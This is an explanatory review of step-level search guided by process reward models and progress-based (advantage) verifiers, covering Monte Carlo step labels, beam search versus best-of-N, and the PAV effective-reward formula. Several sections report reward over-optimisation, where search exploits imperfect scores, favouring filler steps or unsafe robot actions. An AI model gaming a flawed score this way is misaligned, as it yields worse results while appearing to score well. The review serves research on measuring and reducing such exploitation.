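# Progress-based and advantage-based verifiers as safer guides for step-level search

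## Reasoning steps, verifiers and what it means for search to exploit a score

Progress-based verifiers are learned models that score each step in a language model's reasoning by how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. Reinforcement learning researchers call this change the step's advantage, so these verifiers are also called advantage-based. The scores guide a search in which the language model proposes several next steps, the verifier scores them, and a simple program keeps the highest-scoring few. The cycle repeats until the model reaches an answer.

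This kind of search often solves problems that a single attempt would miss. Its known weakness is that it can keep a bad step because the verifier scored it too highly. The more candidates the search considers, the more of these scoring errors it can exploit. It is not yet known whether progress scores leave fewer such errors, and most of the relevant experiments were designed to test other things.

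### A reasoning trace as a series of decisions

A written-out solution is a trace. Researchers cut it into steps at some delimiter, usually a line break or a blank line, so that a step is a line or paragraph of working. For an agent that uses tools, a step is one action. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, the paper that introduced process advantage verifiers (PAVs), treat the trace as a sequence of decisions. The state s is the prefix: the problem together with the steps written so far. The action a is the next step, and taking it simply appends it to the prefix. All the randomness sits in the policy, the language model's probability distribution over next steps. At the end an automatic check compares the final answer with the reference answer and returns 1 or 0. Three quantities follow:

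- Q(s, a), the Q-value: the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer if it takes step a from prefix s and then carries on by itself.
- V(s), the value of the prefix: the average of Q(s, a) over the steps that the policy would propose at s.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, or progress, of the step.

Suppose a model has written three lines of algebra and would finish correctly from there 30% of the time. The value of that prefix is 0.3. The model then writes a fourth line that factorises the expression, and from there it would finish correctly 50% of the time. The step's Q-value is 0.5, and its progress is +0.2, the increase over the prefix's value. If the model had restated the question instead, the Q-value would have been near 0.3 and the progress near zero.

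Appending a step involves no chance, so the Q-value of a step equals the value of the prefix it creates, and progress is the success rate after the step minus the success rate before it. When the progress of every step in a finished trace is added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final 1 or 0 minus the chance of success at the outset. Averaged over the policy's own proposals, progress at any prefix is zero. A positive score therefore means that a step is better than what this model usually does from that prefix, so the score depends on the model as much as on the step. A stronger model might succeed from the same three lines 95% of the time, in which case the factorising line could add little progress.

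### What a verifier predicts

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a finished solution. Training one requires only a set of solutions and a way to check their answers, but *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning get a positive label.

A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, but the name covers two different things. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to judge correctness. People marked each step in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels over 75,000 solutions. Training used these labels only up to the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also stops at the first mistake, because "correct" becomes ambiguous for a step that builds on an error. As the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes,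 such labels do not show whether the model is on the right path. For example, a step that restates the question is correct but makes no progress.

The other sort of PRM predicts eventual success, so it is a learned Q-value. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calls it a value model and argues that the two sorts should be kept apart. Its experiments support the distinction, since a PRM's skill at choosing solutions was weak evidence of its skill at finding errors. A PRM trained on 860,000 samples with automatic success labels was slightly better at picking one solution out of eight than one trained on 264,000 samples with human correctness labels (65.9% against 64.9%, averaged over seven benchmarks). It was much worse at locating the first faulty step, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on a measure that balances accuracy on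 flawed and flawless solutions.

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision has an alignment benefit because it rewards a model for reasoning that humans endorse. That benefit comes from the correctness labels. A PRM that predicts success should give a high score to any step that tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not the step is sound, and progress scores share this property. Setlur and colleagues accept this, arguing that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find an answer.

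### Success labels from rollouts

Researchers can't read a Q-value directly from a written solution, so they estimate it with Monte Carlo rollouts, in which a model finishes the solution several times and they count the successes. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method that later work follows. A solution to a problem with a known answer is cut off after some step, a "completer" model writes N continuations from there, and the N final answers are checked. The soft label is the fraction that are right. The hard label is 1 if any of them is right and 0 otherwise. The verifier learns to predict the label from the prefix alone, so at test time it needs neither rollouts nor the reference answer. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations and chose hard labels for convenience, since these fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

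Eight continuations give a coarse estimate. For the example prefix, whose true value is 0.3, the soft label has a standard error of about 0.16, nearly as large as the progress the next step makes. Hard labels are even worse for measuring progress. The chance that at least one of the eight continuations succeeds is 94% when the true value is 0.3 and more than 99% when it is 0.5, so the two prefixes nearly always get the same label, which hides the progress between them.

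The label also depends on the completer. Zhang and colleagues stress that a completer can reach the right answer after a wrong step, or make a mistake after a correct one. They therefore kept only solutions where the rollouts and a second language model agreed on where the error was, discarding about 60% of the data. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for PRMs.

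### Best-of-N and beam search

In best-of-N, the base policy (the model that proposes steps) writes N complete solutions independently, the verifier scores each, and the search returns the one with the highest score. A PRM gives each solution many step scores, which must be reduced to one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, and Wang and colleagues take the lowest. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), using the last step's score worked best.

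Step-level beam search brings the verifier in much earlier:

1. Start from the problem alone.
2. For each prefix in the beam, which holds at most B of them, sample C candidate next steps from the base policy.
3. Score all the extended prefixes, up to B × C of them, with the PRM.
4. Keep the B highest and delete the others.
5. Repeat from the second line until the surviving prefixes are complete solutions or reach a length limit, then choose one of them, often by an outcome score.

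*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses typical settings, with B at 4 and C at 4, 8 or 12, so the search scores up to 48 candidates at each step and keeps four. Over a ten-step solution, the largest setting requires scoring more than 400 prefixes to produce four finished answers. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the appeal of beam search to its focus on the most promising prefixes, whereas best-of-N spends computation finishing even solutions that went wrong on the second line.

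Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, show that the two methods are the same search with different settings. If the number of candidates per round is fixed at N, keeping all N prefixes and continuing each one once gives best-of-N, while keeping only one prefix gives a greedy search that relies entirely on the verifier's top-ranked prefix at every step. Widening a search means raising N, B or C. The search cannot recover a deleted prefix, so one bad ranking early on can determine the outcome.

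### When the score parts from the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard demonstration of what can happen when selecting hard on an imperfect score. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement, called its output the gold score, and trained other, mostly much smaller, proxy models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. They took the gap between the two scores as a sign of how far the optimisation had exploited the proxy.

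*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation narrowly as the regime in which raising the proxy score strictly lowers the true one. For step-level search, a looser definition is more useful. It also includes cases where true success stalls while the score keeps rising, since the extra computation then improves only the score.

A verifier that is right on average can still mislead a search. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) models each score as true quality plus random noise of size σ, with one right candidate among n. The highest-scoring wrong candidate gets a lift of roughly σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) because it is the luckiest of many, while the right candidate gets no such lift. Once the lift exceeds the real quality gap Δ between right and wrong, at about n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²), the model predicts that adding candidates does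 harm.

That prediction depends on the pool containing only one right candidate, however large it grows. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and both normally distributed, harder selection inflates the score but still raises average true quality. A decline in true quality therefore suggests something beyond noise that affects all candidates alike. For instance, the verifier's errors may cluster on particular kinds of bad solution, or right candidates may be very scarce.

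Three measurements can reveal exploitation. The most familiar is a score that rises while accuracy falls as the search widens. In best-of-N, adding solutions to a pool cannot lower its maximum score, so only the accuracy curve is informative. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) reports an early case in which accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to drop.

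Another sign is coverage below that of plain repeated sampling. Coverage, also written Pass@N, is the share of problems for which at least one of N finished solutions is correct. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares the coverage of beam search with that of drawing the same number of complete solutions without a verifier. If beam search covers fewer problems, its pruning has done net harm, which choosing better among the finished solutions cannot undo. The comparison favors beam search, which also generates and discards many partial solutions. But it cannot distinguish a verifier that misranks steps from a beam whose surviving solutions all descend from the same early step and fail together.

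Selection errors show up as viable prefixes that were available to the search but did not survive. Joo and Klabjan call a prefix viable if at least one correct full solution begins with it. Read literally, this is a low bar, because a solution can begin with nonsense, then start over and reach the right answer. Yu and colleagues measure viability with rollouts. They finish each candidate prefix 4 times for grade-school problems (the GSM8K benchmark) or 16 times for competition problems (MATH), and count it as valid if any attempt succeeds. They blame the selection if a round offered valid prefixes and the search kept none, and the base policy if the round offered none. A prefix with a 5% chance of success fails all 16 rollouts 44% of the time, so this test probably undercounts wrongly pruned prefixes for hard problems.

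### The claim under test

Papers on new verifiers mostly compare the accuracy that search reaches with the new score and with the old one at a fixed budget. A gain there doesn't show whether search can exploit the new score. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets but often fell below it at large ones, with the same PRM throughout. Anyone who had run only the small budgets would have misjudged how beam search behaves when widened.

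Under the formula from Dalal and colleagues, a verifier whose quality gap is twice its noise reaches its turning point at about 8 candidates, and one whose gap is three times its noise reaches it at about 91. The sharper verifier should win comfortably at 16 candidates, but at 500 both are past the point where adding candidates helps. The sharper verifier does have a later turning point, but only a sweep over search widths can show it. A gain at a single width could equally come from a verifier whose typical errors are smaller but whose rare errors are as bad as ever.

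The claim that progress scores are harder to exploit is therefore a comparison between verifiers used with the same base policy, search procedure and computation. One verifier scores a prefix by its chance of success. The other either scores steps wholly or partly by progress or is trained to rank steps as true Q-values would. If the claim holds, the search can widen further with the second verifier before accuracy starts to fall or coverage drops below that of repeated sampling, and at a given width it discards fewer viable prefixes.

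Setlur and colleagues do not claim this for PAVs, which add a measure of progress under a second model to the base policy's Q-value. They argue that PAVs improve exploration, because the beam also keeps steps that make progress from less promising prefixes, and that they give more accuracy for the same computation. On verifier error, they say only that a learned PAV will inevitably have fitting errors, which limit the method's performance, and that estimating advantages by direct rollouts might avoid them.

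## What happens when search against ordinary step scores is widened

At small widths, search with an ordinary step score tends to beat sampling without a verifier, sometimes by a wide margin. As the search widens, its gains tend to stall and its lead shrinks, and in several experiments plain sampling overtakes it. A progress score has to do better than this to count as safer, so it matters at what width the stall begins and how much of it the scorer causes.

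### Plain sampling catches up

Yu and colleagues made the most complete measurements. They ran step-level beam search with two base policies, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on GSM8K and MATH. The scorer was either an outcome value model, which learns from finished solutions to predict whether a prefix will end in a correct answer, or a PRM, which judges whether steps are correct. In each case they increased the sample size (the number of finished solutions) and compared the search's coverage with that of repeated sampling.

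Search led at small sample sizes and fell behind at large ones, with both models, both benchmarks and both kinds of scorer. In a follow-up, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, give absolute figures for Mistral 7B on GSM8K:

| Finished solutions | Repeated sampling | Value-guided search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 75.4% | +22.5 |
| 8 | 84.7% | 84.0% | −0.7 |
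| 16 | 90.8% | 85.8% | −5.0 |

Value-guided search's coverage rises by 10.4 points between 1 and 16 solutions, while repeated sampling gains 37.9. Because the search never gets worse in absolute terms here, this is over-optimisation only in the looser sense. Even so, at 16 solutions it leaves about 50% more problems unsolved than sampling does (14.2% against 9.2%).

The search also had ample computation. It sampled eight candidate steps for every prefix in the beam, so a run that finished 16 solutions generated up to 128 candidates at each step. The search that finished one solution generated roughly as much text as eight full attempts, which include at least one right answer 84.7% of the time. The search's single answer is right 75.4% of the time, but the 84.7% figure overstates how useful repeated sampling is to someone who needs one answer and can't check which of the eight is right.

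Dalal and colleagues saw only gains from widening search with a PRM. They ran beams of width 1 to 4, with up to 16 candidates per step, on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. When a Math-Shepherd PRM scored the steps, width 4 beat a single sample by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points for three base policies. When each model's confidence in its own text was used as the score instead, one policy stayed flat and the others lost 5.4 and 3.9 points. The team stopped at width 4 because one subject with one random seed already took about a week on a single GPU, so their results don't show where the PRM's gains end.

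*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) reports a similarly poor result for beam search that keeps the most probable text, across eight models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. Accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions stayed flat or fell as the beams widened. Likelihood is a much cruder guide than a trained verifier, though, so this mostly confirms that the quality of the score limits how well a search can do.

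### Promising steps that the search discarded

A beam of near-duplicates could produce the same coverage gap without any fault in the scorer. Yu and colleagues ran two further tests that help narrow down the cause.

In the first experiment, they fixed the number of finished solutions and sampled more candidates at each round. In the follow-up's version, 16 prefixes survive from pools of 32 to 256, so the share kept falls from one in two to one in sixteen. If the score were perfect, a larger pool should help the search. Yu and colleagues report that coverage did not improve as the pool grew, and sometimes fell. This result is the stronger evidence of exploitation, because the number of finished attempts stays the same and only the selection by score becomes stricter.

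Yu and colleagues' second test, a rollout check, separates selection errors from the base policy's failures to offer a usable step. They attribute the scaling problem to selection errors, in which the value model underrates promising candidates and the search prunes them.

If every surviving prefix really had no chance of success, a selection failure of this kind is a ranking error, because a scorer that ranked prefixes by their true Q-values would have kept a viable one, however slim its chances. Better value estimates could in principle fix such errors. Some are probably close calls, however, since the survivors were only known to have failed every rollout, and a prefix with a small chance of success often does that.

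Zhang and colleagues suggested that value models should guide search better than correctness scores because they predict whether the final answer will be correct. But Yu and colleagues found that repeated sampling overtook search with both value models and PRMs, so scoring steps by expected success instead of correctness doesn't remove the problem.

### Hard problems, easy problems

A search has more coverage to lose on hard problems than on easy ones, even if the verifier is equally good on both. If a model solves an easy problem nine times in ten, two or three independent attempts will nearly always cover it, and the search usually will too, so there is little room for a gap between them. If the model solves a hard problem once in ten attempts, 32 independent attempts will cover it about 97% of the time, but a search that discards the promising line early loses nearly all of that coverage.

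The earlier experiments in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* seem to show the opposite. They tested PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, on 500 MATH problems, sorted into five equal bins by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The search budget ranged from 4 to 256 generations. On the two easiest bins, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. On the third and fourth bins, beam search consistently beat best-of-N. No method made much progress on the hardest bin.

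The argument about hard problems doesn't contradict the PaLM results, because it concerns coverage, while they concern the accuracy of the returned answer. In the PaLM experiments, best-of-N used the same PRM as beam search to pick its answer. On a hard problem, 256 independent attempts may well include a right answer, but the PRM has to pick it from among many wrong ones, and beam search helps by producing more right answers to pick from. Yu and colleagues removed this selection step for repeated sampling by counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Widening a beam on hard problems can therefore improve the answer a user gets, even though the search fails on many problems that the base policy could have solved.

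The researchers suggest that the losses on easy problems occur because the PRM's judgements there are already mostly right, so harder search mainly amplifies whatever spurious features it has learned. This is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition and did not test it.

### What the exploited solutions look like

The PaLM researchers read some of the winning solutions and found degenerate output. Some searches ended in repetitive steps with almost no content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps.

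One printed example shows how the repetition arises. The problem asks how many "daps" equal 42 "baps", given two exchange rates. The solution reaches the right answer, 40, and the PRM scores that line at 0.92. The model then writes several more lines stating that it is done and that this is its final answer, and each scores 0.90 or 0.91. These scores are reasonable predictions of success, since the answer is already on the page and another filler line is unlikely to change it. But a beam search that ranks prefixes by this score does not favor a useful step in another solution over more filler in this one. The filler did no harm here, but it would if the leading solution were wrong and the filler pushed out an unfinished one that was on course for the right answer.

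Another example shows a correct solution that the beam could easily have lost. The problem is to find a point on a line that is equidistant from two other points. The search sets up the distance equation, simplifies it and reaches the correct answer, (8, −2), yet five consecutive steps score between 0.01 and 0.03 and the last line scores only 0.39. These low scores may be accurate, because the PRM was trained to predict how often PaLM finishes correctly from each step, based on 16 rollouts per step, and PaLM may rarely have solved this problem. Still, a competing prefix with a wrong but more familiar approach could have displaced the solution at any of those five steps.

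The researchers first trained a PRM on the human correctness labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected for GPT-4's solutions, and found that even best-of-N easily exploited it. They attributed this to the mismatch between GPT-4's solutions and PaLM's, and trained on PaLM rollouts instead. The beam-search losses on easy problems therefore occurred with a verifier trained on rollouts from the same model that proposes the steps.

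They also tried lookahead search, which generates up to three more steps from each candidate before scoring it. This should give better value estimates, but it did worse than the other methods at the same budget. They suspect exploitation here too. The evidence for this is weak, because three steps of lookahead take four times as much compute per candidate, so the search had only a quarter as many beams.

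### A newer verifier, and longer solutions

PRMs improved after 2024, so old verifiers might explain some of these failures. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a stronger pair on 23 sets of mathematical problems, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base policy and the 7B PRM that Zhang and colleagues had built for the Qwen models.

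Best-of-8 selection by the PRM's final score reached a mean accuracy of 72.7%. Beam search, which kept four prefixes and sampled six continuations of each, reached 71.8% when it ranked prefixes by the latest score and 71.9% when it ranked them by the running total. The differences from best-of-8 were not statistically significant, but beam search generated considerably more text. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the base policy had found many correct answers that the PRM failed to pick out.

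Cinquin and colleagues came closest to testing width with greedy search, which reached 71.6% with 6 candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. The 0.4-point difference is too small to call a decline, and they ran beam search at only one setting, so their study gives more evidence that widening the search doesn't help than that it does increasing harm.

Greedy best-first search was the one method that did collapse. It always extends the highest-scoring unfinished prefix anywhere in the tree and stops at the first complete solution. It scored 46.0%, and 48.1% with an adjustment that favoured deeper prefixes. Unlike beam search, it has to compare prefixes of different lengths, such as one with two lines and one with ten, and the PRM's scores don't seem comparable across depths.

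Cinquin and colleagues attribute the weakness of tree search to poor scores early in a solution. The PRM's score had a correlation of about 0.5 with whether the final answer was right when measured near the end of a solution, and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was also lower on problem sets unlike those in the PRM's training data. They interpret the weaker correlation at earlier steps as a failure to assign credit to those steps, but even a perfect value estimate would show a drop, because much of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet. Better evidence for their interpretation is that Monte Carlo tree search, which in their version used the PRM only on finished solutions, had the best average rank of the tree searches.

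A search has to rely on those early scores whatever makes them weak, and it uses them for more decisions when the solution is longer. Joo and Klabjan explain mathematically how the search then comes to pick mostly candidates whose scores are too high by chance.

In 2026, *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* described an already known failure mode in which PRM scores stop tracking real reasoning ability at large search budgets. It proposed a second model that predicts where the PRM is unreliable, so that the search can explore more there. This model did well on held-out data similar to its training data. When used in search, it only matched ordinary beam search for instruction-tuned base policies, and it made results steadily worse as computation grew for policies trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

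### Predicted reward up, true reward down

In the mathematics experiments, researchers mostly infer exploitation from success that stalls or falls. In robot simulators, they can check for it more directly by scoring the same selected action with both the flawed verifier and an accurate one.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, widened this kind of search for π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed N short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted where each would lead over the next five control steps, and a score gave equal weight to safety and task progress. The researchers then introduced errors into the simulator, either by adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects or by making the simulated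 arm respond too strongly or too weakly. These errors did not affect the robot's actual environment or the "clean" reward that the researchers computed afterwards for the chosen action.

In a frying-pan placement task with noisy object positions, raising N from 5 to 75 increased the mean predicted reward of the chosen actions from 0.1189 to 0.1957, while their clean reward fell from 0.00356 to −0.00135. The fall is consistent with exploitation, but it is tiny, and the robot hardly ever completed the task at either setting, though it always did with an accurate verifier. The practical loss was larger in a can-handover task, where completion fell from five runs in ten at N = 5 to one in ten at N = 75.

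Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results. Across all 60 test cases and all three kinds of error, more candidates still raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75, compared with 49.8% for the accurate verifier. The accurate verifier cut the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5%, while the flawed ones cut it only to 9.1%. Search with a flawed score can therefore improve average performance slightly while losing most of the possible safety gain.

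They also replayed saved decisions with different numbers of candidates, each time choosing the best action that the flawed verifier rated safe. The number of chosen actions that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Some of that rise may be an artefact, because the count excluded decisions where the verifier rated no candidate safe, and there were 268 of these with 5 candidates but none with 75.

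The researchers put these errors in by hand. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found much larger losses with scorers that learned from preference labels and made their own mistakes. Their planner sampled 256 action plans around those of an imitation-trained policy and varied how much weight it gave the highest-scoring ones. On a simulated running robot, the hardest search cut the true return from 480 to 262 with a scorer trained on crowd workers' labels. With the true reward as the scorer, the same change raised the return from 884 to 980. With a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, all but the gentler searches left a drawer shut in all 20 runs, although the imitation policy on its own opened it every time.

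Those scorers had looked accurate beforehand, agreeing with 75% to 97% of held-out labels. Bakshi and Bose argue that the relevant error is the scorer's error on the plans the search generates, which ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. The same caution applies to a progress verifier with a low test error.

The robot experiments come closest to testing a progress score, though a hand-built one. The task part of Khattar and colleagues' score mostly measured change over the five predicted steps, such as how much nearer the gripper had moved to the object. Search still exploited it. Measuring change gave no protection because all N candidates started from the same position. Subtracting the starting distance changed every candidate's score by the same amount and left their ranking unchanged, apart from the effects of capping extreme values.

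Likewise, Cinquin and colleagues' greedy search in mathematics would have chosen exactly the same steps, with 6 candidates or with 20, if it had used the change in the PRM's score since the previous step instead of the score itself. Subtracting the previous step's score can change the outcome only when a search compares steps from different prefixes, as a wider beam does. A progress score can also differ from an ordinary step score by measuring success under another model or by coming from a verifier trained separately to score progress. The mathematics experiments tested neither of these kinds of score, since they used correctness, expected success or the model's own confidence.

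## How process advantage verifiers score a step

Setlur and colleagues argue for progress scores with an example in which beam search chooses between steps from two different prefixes. Subtracting each prefix's value from the value of its step can change how the steps rank.

### Two prefixes and room for two steps

Call the prefixes X and Y. The base policy would finish correctly from X 60% of the time and from Y 30% of the time. It proposes three steps from each:

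| Step | Value of the prefix | Q-value of the step | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| X2 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| X3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Y1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Y2 | 0.30 | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Y3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.05 |

The beam has room for two steps. If the search ranks steps by Q-value, it keeps X1 and X2. It keeps X2 even though that step made success less likely, and drops Y1, which raised the chance of success more than any other step. Prefix Y is then gone from the search. Setlur and colleagues object that a Q-value mixes the quality of the step with the promise of the prefix it started from, so X2 scores well only because X was already promising.

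*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) points out that beam search compares both steps that share a prefix and separate lines of reasoning. In the table, Q-values and progress rank steps differently only when a step from X is compared with a step from Y.

Dropping Y1 was not obviously a mistake. If the Q-values are exact and the base policy finishes each surviving prefix once, keeping X1 and X2 gives an 86.5% chance of at least one right answer, compared with 85.0% for X1 and Y1. The argument for keeping Y1 must instead be that the search will go on selecting among later steps and that the estimates may be wrong, in which case two survivors from X would share any flaw in X. Setlur and colleagues use the example to argue for exploration, but add that the problem won't arise on every question and matters less the more prefixes the beam can hold.

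### Promise plus a weighted bonus for progress

Progress alone would make a poor score. A nearly finished correct solution makes little further progress, so a prefix that had just climbed from a 1% to a 10% chance of success would push it out of the beam. Setlur and colleagues therefore keep the Q-value and add progress to it as a bonus. They call the sum the effective reward:

effective reward = Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

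Here π is the base policy, μ is the prover policy under which progress is measured, and α sets the size of the bonus.

The formula comes from reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model's probabilities to raise its expected reward. The usual objective is the chance that the final answer is correct. Setlur and colleagues add a bonus to this objective, equal to α times the prover's progress, summed over the steps of the solution. They then differentiate with respect to the policy, holding fixed the mix of prefixes at which the policy earns the bonus. The result is a sum over steps, in which the gradient of each step's log-probability is multiplied by Q^π + αA^μ. That factor measures how strongly training would push the policy towards the step, and Setlur and colleagues reuse it to rank steps in a beam. The reuse is reasonable, but it is an analogy, because the derivation doesn't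 cover a search that deletes prefixes.

In the same example, with the base policy as its own prover and α = 0.5, X1 now scores 0.75, Y1 scores 0.60 and X2 scores 0.525, so the beam keeps one step from each prefix. Y1 overtakes X2 only if α is above 0.2 (at 0.2 they tie at 0.54), and overtakes X1 only if α is above 2. When α is between 0.2 and 2, the Q-value keeps X1, the most promising step, in the beam, and the bonus gives the other place to Y1.

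The bonus covers only the latest step. One round later, Y1's gain of 0.20 no longer counts, and its prefix is ranked on its value of 0.50 plus whatever the next step adds. An unpromising line of reasoning can therefore survive briefly, but it has to keep improving to remain in the search.

The progress bonus makes highly rated filler easier to displace, but not by much. In the PaLM experiments, the PRM scored the filler at about 0.90. Filler makes no progress, so its effective reward is also about 0.90. With α at 0.5, a competing step with a Q-value of 0.60 can beat it only by raising the prover's chance of success by more than 60 percentage points.

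In an appendix to the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Setlur and colleagues note that the bonus is a form of potential-based reward shaping, meaning that it equals the change, from one prefix to the next, in a quantity that depends only on the prefix. An established theorem says that adding such a bonus to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Intuitively, the bonuses along a complete solution mostly cancel when added up, as progress scores do. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) similarly proves that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, while Q-functions used as rewards can lead to worse results. These guarantees apply to a policy that maximises the total reward over whole solutions. Beam search acts on one bonus at a time and cannot recover prefixes it deletes, so an optimal reward for training may still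 be a poor guide for a narrow beam.

### Why the prover should be a different policy

The simplest choice of prover is the base policy itself, but this doesn't help in training. Adding the same amount to the score of every step available at a prefix doesn't change the average policy-gradient update. The policy's own advantages are its Q-values minus the prefix's value, which is the same for every step, so both give the same average update. Adding α times the advantage to the Q-value therefore only multiplies the average update by 1 + α, which amounts to a higher learning rate.

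This argument doesn't apply to search, because the bonus still changes comparisons between prefixes when the base policy is the prover, as it did for X2 and Y1. For search, Setlur and colleagues make only the narrower claim that a poor base policy fails from nearly every prefix, so its Q-values and its progress are both close to zero and the bonus adds almost nothing. A very weak prover has the same problem.

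A very strong prover fails for the opposite reason, because it can succeed even after a bad step. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the simultaneous equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. The base policy proposes two first steps. One correctly eliminates y by doubling the first equation and subtracting the second. The other incorrectly derives 10x + 9y = 25. A strong prover continuing from the incorrect step identifies the error, solves the equations its own way and gets x = 1, y = 7. It would also reach this answer from the correct step, so neither step changes its chance of success and both score zero. A more modest prover succeeds from the correct step but fails from the incorrect one, so its progress scores distinguish the two.

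Setlur and colleagues found that giving a strong prover less credit for longer solutions worked worse in training than using a weaker prover. Recovering from a wrong step should take the prover longer, but they explain that a strong prover ignores what the base policy has written and starts again, which takes about the same number of steps from any point. They also tested a toy task in which a model had to learn a hidden sequence of five tokens, using almost exact values instead of a learned verifier. In that task, progress helped training only when the prover was moderately strong.

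They call a suitable prover *complementary* to the base policy, and the term combines two requirements:

- The prover distinguishes between the steps that the base policy proposes. Formally, the variance of A^μ(s, a) over those steps is large.
- The prover does not disagree too much with the base policy about which steps are good. Formally, the average of A^μ(s, a) · A^π(s, a) over the same steps is not too negative.

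A base policy might be equally likely to write either of two steps, and then succeed 2% of the time after one and 10% after the other. Its own progress scores for the steps are −0.04 and +0.04, which a noisy verifier could easily confuse. A prover that succeeds 30% and 70% of the time from the same two steps spreads the scores to −0.20 and +0.20, multiplying the variance by 25. If the prover's success rates were reversed, the spread would be the same, but the bonus would favor the step from which the base policy is less likely to succeed. That would hurt a search, because the base policy has to write the rest of the solution.

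A prover can meet both requirements even if it is weaker than the base policy. Setlur and colleagues support this with a theorem about an idealised training update and with experiments in which a smaller Gemma model (one of Google's open-weight models) was the better prover for a larger one.

### Best-of-K provers

Most of their search experiments do not need a different language model as prover. They define one from the base policy: let it attempt the rest of the solution K times, and count the result as a success if any attempt is right. This is the best-of-K policy, on the assumption that a perfect judge picks among the K attempts. If the base policy succeeds with probability Q^π after a given step, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − Q^π)^K, so

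Q^μ(s, a) = 1 − (1 − Q^π(s, a))^K

With K = 1 the prover is the base policy. Larger values give steadily stronger provers, and the curve flattens early:

| Base policy's Q-value | Best-of-4 prover | Best-of-32 prover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.275 |
| 0.05 | 0.185 | 0.806 |
| 0.10 | 0.344 | 0.966 |
| 0.30 | 0.760 | 1.000 |
| 0.50 | 0.938 | 1.000 |
| 0.70 | 0.992 | 1.000 |

A step that raises the base policy's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.50 makes progress of +0.20 under the base policy, +0.18 under best-of-4 and about +0.00001 under best-of-32. The best-of-32 prover is already almost certain to succeed before the step, so its scores barely separate good steps from bad ones. When the base policy rarely succeeds, however, best-of-32 is more sensitive than best-of-4. A step from 0.01 to 0.05 earns +0.15 under best-of-4 and +0.53 under best-of-32.

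Setlur and colleagues make the same point algebraically. When Q^π is small compared with 1/K, the formula is close to K · Q^π, so differences between steps grow by a factor of K and their variance by K². The right K therefore depends on how hard the problem is for the base policy, so a single value for a whole benchmark is a compromise. They chose K = 4 for all three base policies.

A best-of-K prover with K above 1 also makes average progress over the base policy's proposals zero or lower, instead of exactly zero. This is because K attempts from the same step are less likely to succeed than K attempts that may each choose a different step. An ordinary step from an uncertain prefix can therefore score below zero.

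For prefixes X and Y, scoring with the best-of-4 prover and α = 0.5 gives 0.709 for X1, 0.589 for Y1 and 0.542 for X2, so the beam still keeps Y1. With α = 0.2, which the researchers used for their largest model, X2 scores 0.547 and Y1 scores 0.536, so the beam keeps the same steps it would have kept using Q-values alone. With a best-of-32 prover, every bonus in the example is practically zero, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the Q-values.

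### Training the verifier

The three base policies were Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on the MATH benchmark. Setlur and colleagues trained a network to predict Q-values and computed progress by subtraction, rather than training the network to output advantages directly.

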